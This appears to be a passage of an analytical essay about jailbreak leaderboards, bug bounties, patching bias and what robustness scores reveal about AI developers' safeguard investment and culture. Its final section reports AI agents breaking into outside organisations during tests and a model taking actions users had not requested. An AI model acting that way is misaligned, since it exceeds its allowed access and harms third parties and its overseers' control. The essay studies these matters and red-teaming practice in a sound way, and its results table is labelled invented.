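All this takes staff and data. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number working on its cyber safeguards. After the suspension, it announced a team to monitor reports of jailbreaks around the clock. It also requires Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks, a policy it says has "real costs" for its relationships with customers.

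Some jailbreaks take longer to fix than others, no matter how many people are on call. The draft severity scale that Anthropic published with Fable 5's return lets assessors rate a jailbreak as more severe if it exploits a fundamental capability and will take a long time to patch.

The main developers offer outside researchers very different ways to report a jailbreak. The table shows the position in July and August 2026.

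| Developer | Channel for jailbreaks | Payment | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology bounty; only GPT-5.6 in scope after 27 July | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion | Application and non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) | Bounty programme | Bounty | Application and non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic (cyber) | Programme for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws | None | Open to anyone; researchers may publish once they agree the timing |
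| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | None | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | None | Its bounty excludes model issues |
| Meta | Excluded from its disclosure programme | None | – |

OpenAI's offer has become more generous. In July, OpenAI (2025) promised $25,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to ten biology and chemistry questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened in April with the same top prize for only five questions, and OpenAI later doubled it. A higher reward may mean that jailbreaks have become harder to find, or that too few skilled people were applying.

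Outsiders know so little about fix times partly because of non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's bounty forbids participants to discuss even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent, and OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think these terms protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. Both have a stake in the dispute, since they have reported jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, but they describe the terms accurately.

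Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Gemini's refusal rate on BioTIER rose by 28 points within weeks, which partly contradicts this claim. However, Google may have spent much longer preparing the filter behind this increase, and plain requests are easier to block than jailbreaks.

A bounty also gives a developer jailbreaks to use in its own tests. Zhu and colleagues took some of their 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bounty programme and others from specialists at the UK and US government institutes. A company without such sources must rely more on published attacks, and will probably learn less about those that skilled people keep private.

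### When only some developers see the attacks early

Organisations that publish comparisons sometimes help developers fix their models first. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI says that it fully bypassed GPT-5's real-time safeguards and that OpenAI mitigated the problem before release. FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI kept the defences it built against FAR.AI's methods, it had an advantage over any company facing those methods for the first time. Davies describes similar work by the UK AI Security Institute with OpenAI and Anthropic.

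The possible size of this effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that two models are equally weak and a tester's attacks would succeed on each at a rate s. One developer has already seen a share d of those attacks and has blocked exactly those. Its measured rate is then:

measured ASR = (1 − d) × s

With s = 20% and d = 60%, that developer scores 8% and its rival 20%. The rival looks two and a half times as vulnerable, although an attacker with new methods would succeed equally often against both.

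It is unclear how much this skewed FAR.AI's leaderboard. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that FAR.AI tests models before release for many developers, so OpenAI may not have been the only developer with an advantage. A company that invites outsiders to break its model before launch, then fixes what they find, has made the product safer, but the same tester's attacks are no longer a neutral test of it.

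Developers can also improve their safeguards between a test and its publication. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report before it released the leaderboard, partly so that they could do this. If Google's and SpaceXAI's scores rise when someone reruns the same attacks, that will show that the companies responded to the report, but not whether they fixed weaknesses it didn't cover.

### Testing published attacks against fresh variants

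A tester can separate narrow patches from general defences by running published attacks alongside new ones from the same families:

1. Collect published attacks and write several fresh variants of each, using the same basic technique with new wording. Randomly divide the variants into two sets.
2. Run the published attacks and one set of variants on an open-weight model with few safeguards. If the variants work much better or worse there, they aren't a fair match. Check the second set in the same way.
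3. On one day, run the published attacks and the first set on every developer's model, with the same requests and number of attempts.
4. Send everything used so far to all the developers at the same time.
5. After 30 days, rerun those attacks and run the second set for the first time.

Each round should also include harmless requests, since a developer could pass by refusing far more requests of every kind. Testers must not run the second set on hosted models until the end, because a developer can study anything sent to its servers.

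The results in this table are invented.

| Attack success rate | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day, published attacks | 2% | 2% | 30% |
| First day, first set of variants | 30% | 4% | 30% |
| After 30 days, first set of variants | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| After 30 days, second set of variants | 29% | 3% | 6% |

On published attacks alone, A and B are tied and C looks 15 times as vulnerable. The fresh variants show that A had mostly blocked known prompts, while B's defence also worked on new wording. With 500 independent attempts in each cell, the 95% interval for A's gap between published attacks and variants is about 24 to 32 points. B's is about zero to 4 points, so its defence may work equally well on both.

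A and C had been equally weak against new wording. In the retest, both blocked the variants they had received, but only C's fix also stopped most of the ones it hadn't seen. C ended up much better protected than A, even though it started with the worst score on published attacks.

In F5 Labs' August ranking, Grok 4.5 had the lowest security score of any model, at 45.20. A later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* puts Grok 4.7 High third, at 93.31. The newer model may have much better safeguards, or SpaceXAI may have trained it against known attacks. Success rates on new variants of those attacks would help to show which is more likely.

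### Whether patching should count in a developer's favour

A comparison should give developers some credit for patches, even though patches make a model look stronger than it would be against a new attack. Many attackers will start with whatever they can find online, so blocking published jailbreaks protects people even if it does nothing against experts. And a company that can repair its safeguards within days must be paying for people and systems that a slower company may lack.

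But patch speed is only a rough measure of that spending. A company can block one prompt quickly and cheaply, whereas a general fix may take weeks of training and testing. A company with good general defences may also have few jailbreaks to fix, so counting patches would penalise some of the best-defended companies.

A patch is also weaker evidence of sustained investment if the developer made it under pressure. Anthropic built its new classifier for Fable 5 while its flagship was offline and the government was waiting for an answer, when almost any company would have hurried. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect the same pressure explains why Anthropic opened its cyber programme to everyone but kept its programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks closed. A quick, general fix for a jailbreak that had attracted no publicity would be better evidence, but under the current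 agreements the public would rarely hear about it.

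## Weighing a gap as evidence of investment and of culture

On FAR.AI's leaderboard, the Claude and GPT models had no universal jailbreaks, while Gemini and Grok had many. This gap remains after most of the checks so far, including the one for age. Readers still have to decide how much it should change their view of each company's investment in safeguards, and whether it should change their view of the company's culture at all.

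### From a test result to a probability

A likelihood ratio compares how probable a result is if a claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. Here the claim is that a company invested heavily in safeguards for the subjects tested, for example by keeping a dedicated team on them for a year or more. If a model "holds" when testers find no universal jailbreak, then:

odds of high investment after the test = odds before × P(holds | high investment) / P(holds | low investment)

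Suppose, for illustration, that a model would withstand jailbreak attempts with probability 0.8 if its developer had invested heavily in safety and 0.1 if it hadn't. Nobody has measured these probabilities. The likelihood ratio is 8, so if the model withstands the attempts, a reader who started with even odds should be 8/9, or 89%, confident that the developer invested heavily. A reader who started at 20% should end up at 67%.

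The most disputable figure is the 0.1 probability that a company that has invested little would still resist the attacks. It may have patched the attacks in the test, or the attacks may be weak. If either possibility raises the probability to 0.3, the ratio drops to about 2.7, and even prior odds lead to a probability of only 73%.

| Chance of holding despite low investment | Probability of high investment if the model holds | Probability of high investment if it breaks |
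|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 73% | 22% |

Making the test easier lowers the estimate for a model that withstands it by 16 points, but changes the estimate for a model that fails by only four. Doubts about FAR.AI's attacks therefore mostly weaken the case for crediting Anthropic and OpenAI, and do little to help Google and SpaceXAI.

There are good reasons to doubt that FAR.AI's test was hard. All its attacks were static, and most were adapted from public sources. Timm and colleagues present the test as a "Minimal Standard" that developers can meet by implementing defences that others have already described publicly and use in their products. If that's right, a company could pass by copying its rivals, without doing years of its own research. But two of the four developers failed, so either copying is harder than it sounds or those two hadn't made it a priority. I would be surprised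 if the right number were as low as 0.1, but 0.3 may favour the doubters too much.

### When a second test adds little

If two tests were independent, a reader could multiply their likelihood ratios. Two ratios of 8 would give 64, which would raise a probability of 50% to more than 98%.

Tests that share attacks don't work this way. A developer that has blocked the attacks in the first test will probably also pass a second test built from them, however little it invested. The second ratio has to take the first result into account:

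combined ratio = first ratio × P(holds again | held before, high investment) / P(holds again | held before, low investment)

Suppose these two probabilities are 0.96 and 0.80. The second ratio is then 1.2, the combined ratio is 9.6, and the reader's confidence rises from 89% to 91% rather than to 98%.

Two tests can overlap even if they share no prompts. One classifier may protect several models, so the two Claude and two GPT models that held on the leaderboard are closer to two pieces of evidence than to four. The testers may also have helped to build the defence. According to the system card that OpenAI published in July 2025, FAR.AI spent 40 hours attacking ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for users, and found three partial vulnerabilities, which got past some layers of defence but not all. Anthropic had similar help from FAR.AI, the UK AI Security Institute and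 CAISI, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) thank in *Constitutional Classifiers++* for attacking versions of the company's classifiers.

So when FAR.AI and the UK institute both report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's defences are strong, their findings share a history.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI put into their safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI have published fragmentary information about what they spent, so readers don't have to infer investment from scores alone.

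Anthropic's main defence is a set of classifiers trained on examples that an AI model generates from written rules about what is allowed. Sharma, Tong and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). They estimate participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

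The prototype refused too many ordinary requests to be practical, so the team built a second version. It increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of real traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. People often quote the 23.7% together with the 3,000 hours of human attacks, but only the prototype went through those attacks.

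A year later, Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Added computing cost, relative to the previous generation | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
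| Previous generation: separate checks on requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap first check, with suspicious cases sent to a better classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe of the model's internal activity first, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The last design used about a twenty-ninth as much computing power as the first. Anthropic had paid for a year of research to achieve that reduction, so a reader who measured investment by computing use would wrongly conclude that it had nearly stopped investing. A low figure may also mean that a company bought a cheap, poor classifier. The computing power a safeguard uses is therefore useful evidence only alongside the safeguard's age and the work behind it.

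The improvement in robustness is less certain than the savings. If the first and last designs were equally robust, chance would still produce a split at least this favourable to the new one about 15% of the time, given the number of queries each faced. The two systems also protected different Claude models, and the target questions and bounties changed between rounds. The refusal rate fell from 0.073% for the previous-generation system in the four-way comparison to 0.05% for the new one. The fall looks larger in the paper's introduction, which compares the new rate with the 0.38% in Sharma and colleagues' paper.

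In about 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got the last design to answer all eight questions. Participants had not found one for the earlier two-stage design either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty can therefore miss attacks that other people would find.

OpenAI has spent on different safeguards. The ChatGPT Agent system card describes two layers of monitoring that run on all of the product's traffic. The first picks out conversations about biology, and the second is a reasoning model that classifies whether an answer is too dangerous to show. OpenAI chose to catch more dangerous content even though this meant blocking more harmless content. On a deliberately difficult test set, the second monitor caught 84% of the content it should have flagged, and about 35% of what it flagged was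 harmless. The harmless share would be different in ordinary traffic.

OpenAI hired 16 experienced red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. They made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI says it either fixed each of those before launch or decided on review that the content was allowed. This testing took real effort, but it doesn't show how hard the next vulnerability would have been to find.

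By the following summer, OpenAI was relying more on automated attackers. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks, which equals about 80 Nvidia A100 chips running for a year. At an assumed rental price of $1 to $2 an hour, that would cost $700,000 to $1.4 million, which is not much for a company that trains frontier models. The engineers who built the system may well have cost more. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a separate model that the company trained to find weaknesses in its other models, and the GPU hours may not include that investment.

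The usefulness lost to safeguards is harder to measure. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, but can also hinder harmless users. It lets those users retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Without the safeguards around the model, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5, so the extra protection seems to come mainly from those safeguards.

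Some of OpenAI's investment was in cooperation with the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased safeguard prototypes, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and access to its safety monitors' reasoning. It also switched off individual defences so that the institute could test the others.

The UK AI Security Institute reports that safeguards against biological misuse improved markedly after several companies deployed extra layers of defence and put more effort into finding and fixing universal jailbreaks. This timing is better evidence of investment than a single ranking.

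The case that Anthropic and OpenAI invested heavily doesn't depend on the leaderboard. The leaderboard adds evidence that the investment worked, at least against static attacks. None of this shows which company spent more. Neither gives a budget or a headcount for this work, and 3,000 hours of human attacks can't be compared directly with 700,000 hours of computing.

### Silence about spending

The lack of such figures for Google and SpaceXAI may only mean that the companies don't publish them, so it doesn't show that they spent nothing.

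Safety reports can be a misleading guide to a developer's investment. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a FAR.AI analysis of models from around early 2025, checked whether companies reported dangerous capabilities before safeguards, the effect of the safeguards, or both. OpenAI reported both for o1. Google reported only tests with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, with little detail. Anthropic reported only capabilities for Claude 3.5, with no tests of the finished safeguards. Yet by January 2025, Anthropic had put a prototype classifier built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet through thousands of hours of attacks. A reader who relied on the model's safety report would have missed this work, which was one of the largest efforts in the industry.

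Companies can also have a decent reason to disclose little. Sharma and colleagues leave out some details of their method to protect the system, and OpenAI kept parts of its internal safeguards report private because attackers could use them. This reason applies more to technical details than to totals. For example, publishing the number of people who work on safeguards would hardly help anyone build a jailbreak.

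Outside tests give some evidence of the defences the two quieter companies have built. In biology, both companies' systems blocked most of FAR.AI's plain requests before the model wrote anything, and random search found no universal jailbreak on either flagship model. Both companies have clearly spent something on defences, including defences for biology.

The weak results came in the other subjects. They support the claim that by July 2026 neither Google nor SpaceXAI had put enough into defending its flagship model against common jailbreaks in chemistry, explosives, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyber, but it would be too strong to say that the two companies don't invest in safeguards. The narrower criticism is still serious, because other developers had publicly described workable defences by then, so a lack of known methods can't have been the main obstacle.

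The failure may also extend beyond the subjects tested. Timm and colleagues point out that developers have worked hardest on safeguards against biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a model that fails on these is probably weak elsewhere. Success on these subjects doesn't show that a model is robust elsewhere, since a classifier covers only the subjects it was trained on.

### Agreement with other assessments

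The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform put the same two companies on top as FAR.AI did. The platform launched in China in 2025 and follows models from 15 developers. Its report for the third quarter of that year includes results on StrongREJECT, a benchmark it ran with 31 jailbreak methods, where a higher score means a safer model. Only 40% of the models scored above 80, and a fifth scored below 60. Claude and GPT were the only families that consistently stayed above 80.

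Anthropic and OpenAI's lead probably reflects sustained work, because they also led when the platform tested older models with a different benchmark, almost a year before FAR.AI did. Merely patching a few attacks before the leaderboard came out would not explain their lead in 2025.

But the two tests aren't independent, because the jailbreaks in StrongREJECT are published and FAR.AI took most of its techniques from the same public pool of papers, code and forums. A developer that trained its models to resist well-known jailbreaks would do well on both. In the earlier formula, the second ratio is above 1 but well below 8. Tests with private or adaptive attacks would add more evidence.

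The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on their safety practices as a whole, but its evidence includes Stanford benchmark results that the institute compiled in November 2025, among them scores for harmful requests on HarmBench. To the extent that these results affect a company's grade, a reader who cites the index to confirm a jailbreak ranking is partly counting safety test scores twice. It is better to leave out the grades that rest on model tests and see whether the same companies lead on governance and risk assessment. Even then, an index that relies on published documents favors companies that disclose more, so a secretive company that spends a lot on safety could still get a poor grade.

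### Other reasons to build safeguards

Inferring a company's safety culture from its investment is harder, because the company can have several reasons to build good safeguards even if its managers care little about harm.

A company that fears lawsuits may pay for better safeguards whatever its managers think about the victims. Timm and colleagues cite a BBC report on a Florida lawsuit alleging that OpenAI let ChatGPT aid and abet mass shooters. They also write that robust safeguards are "increasingly expected by governments around the world", so a developer may need them to keep its contracts or avoid new rules. Business customers don't want a chatbot that might bring them bad publicity, and a leaderboard gives the marketing department a reason to care about jailbreaks too.

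These motives should lead companies to prioritise different safeguards. A company worried about lawsuits would concentrate on cases with an identifiable victim, such as violence planned with a chatbot. One that mainly wants to please business customers would put prompt injection and data leaks first. Pressure from governments would favour safeguards against biological weapons and cyberattacks, but a company that cared most about preventing mass casualties would prioritise the same ones. The UK institute often found jailbreaks much harder to develop for biology than for other subjects, which is compatible with either motive.

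Anthropic and OpenAI both tie their safeguards to rules they wrote themselves. Sharma and colleagues worked under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI designed the ChatGPT Agent safeguards under its Preparedness Framework. Self-imposed rules are better evidence of culture than a court order would be, though a company may also adopt them to try to avoid stricter ones.

The earlier likelihood ratio can show how much these motives matter. Again, the numbers are invented. Suppose that 80% of companies with a good safety culture invest heavily in jailbreak defences, and that 50% of those with a poor culture do so for commercial or legal reasons. Suppose also that culture affects the test only through investment. With the original chances of holding (0.8 under high investment and 0.1 under low):

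P(holds | good culture) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66

P(holds | poor culture) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

Starting from even odds, a model that holds makes a good culture 59% likely. The same result made high investment 89% likely.

A better jailbreak test would hardly help, because even a reader who knew that the company had invested heavily would reach only 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or 62%. To learn more about culture, the reader needs evidence that the company does things that one with purely commercial motives would be unlikely to do.

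Although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could help a novice cause severe harm, it treated the product as highly capable in biology and added the safeguards its framework requires for such models. *Risky Business*, an analysis from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises this as a precaution that other developers should copy. The decision is better evidence about OpenAI's priorities than a good robustness score, because OpenAI could have waited for clearer proof and avoided the extra work. It is still limited evidence, because it was a single decision and OpenAI launched the product anyway.

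### The break-ins of July 2026

In the month that Anthropic and OpenAI led FAR.AI's ranking, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Leading the ranking therefore does not prove that a company has a careful culture, since both leaders had failed to contain their own systems.

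One answer is that jailbreak defence is a narrow product of a developer's culture. It protects against customers who ask for forbidden help. In the July incidents, the models were working for their developers, and no malicious customer had to trick them. Preventing such failures takes isolated test environments, tight limits on what AI agents can reach, and staff who check what the agents are doing. A classifier trained to spot questions about nerve agents doesn't provide any of these safeguards, and a jailbreak leaderboard doesn't show whether a developer has them.

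Jailbreak robustness can improve from one model to the next while the model's own behavior gets worse, so a buyer who looks only at jailbreaks can miss the decline. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, dated 9 July, calls the launch safeguards the company's most robust yet. It also reports that in agentic coding tasks, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended, including by taking actions they hadn't asked for, although this remained rare.

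On this reading, the incidents don't make the leaderboard wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI had invested heavily in keeping customers from misusing their models, but had not been careful enough in their own tests of those models.

The other answer is that every company that runs powerful agents will have accidents, and that how it responds shows its culture more clearly. Both companies published accounts of what happened. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its own investigation of the OpenAI incident, so the public didn't have to rely only on the company's version. Organisations with a poor safety culture tend to hide their mistakes, which makes it hard for outsiders to learn from them.

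This argument has some force, especially when someone compares these companies with others that have reported no such incident. A reader sees an incident only if it happens, the company notices it and somebody makes it public:

chance of a public incident = chance it happens × chance the company notices × chance it becomes public

Suppose a careful company has a 20% chance of a serious incident in a given year, notices 90% of incidents and discloses 90% of those it notices. The public then has about a 16% chance of hearing of one. If a careless company has a 40% chance of an incident but notices only 40% and discloses 30% of those, the public has about a 5% chance of hearing of one. The careless company is twice as likely to have an incident, but the public is about a third as likely to hear of it. A clean public record at Google or SpaceXAI is therefore weak evidence that either handles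 its agents better.

But disclosure deserves less credit when a company has little choice. Hugging Face was a victim with its own security staff and strong reasons to speak up, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the break-in secret for long. A better test is whether a company discloses an incident that it found in its own records and that nobody else would have noticed. Other better tests are how soon it warns the affected organisations, whether it gives outside investigators the full logs, and whether it makes a real sacrifice, such as stopping a profitable project until the problem is fixed.

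I find the first reading more convincing as an account of what went wrong, and the second more useful for judging the companies from now on. The break-ins are direct evidence of poor containment, and good reports afterwards don't change that. The break-ins also don't change FAR.AI's result, which is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI had invested more than Google and SpaceXAI in stopping common jailbreaks, but weak evidence about how any of the four behaves when the danger comes from its own experiments.
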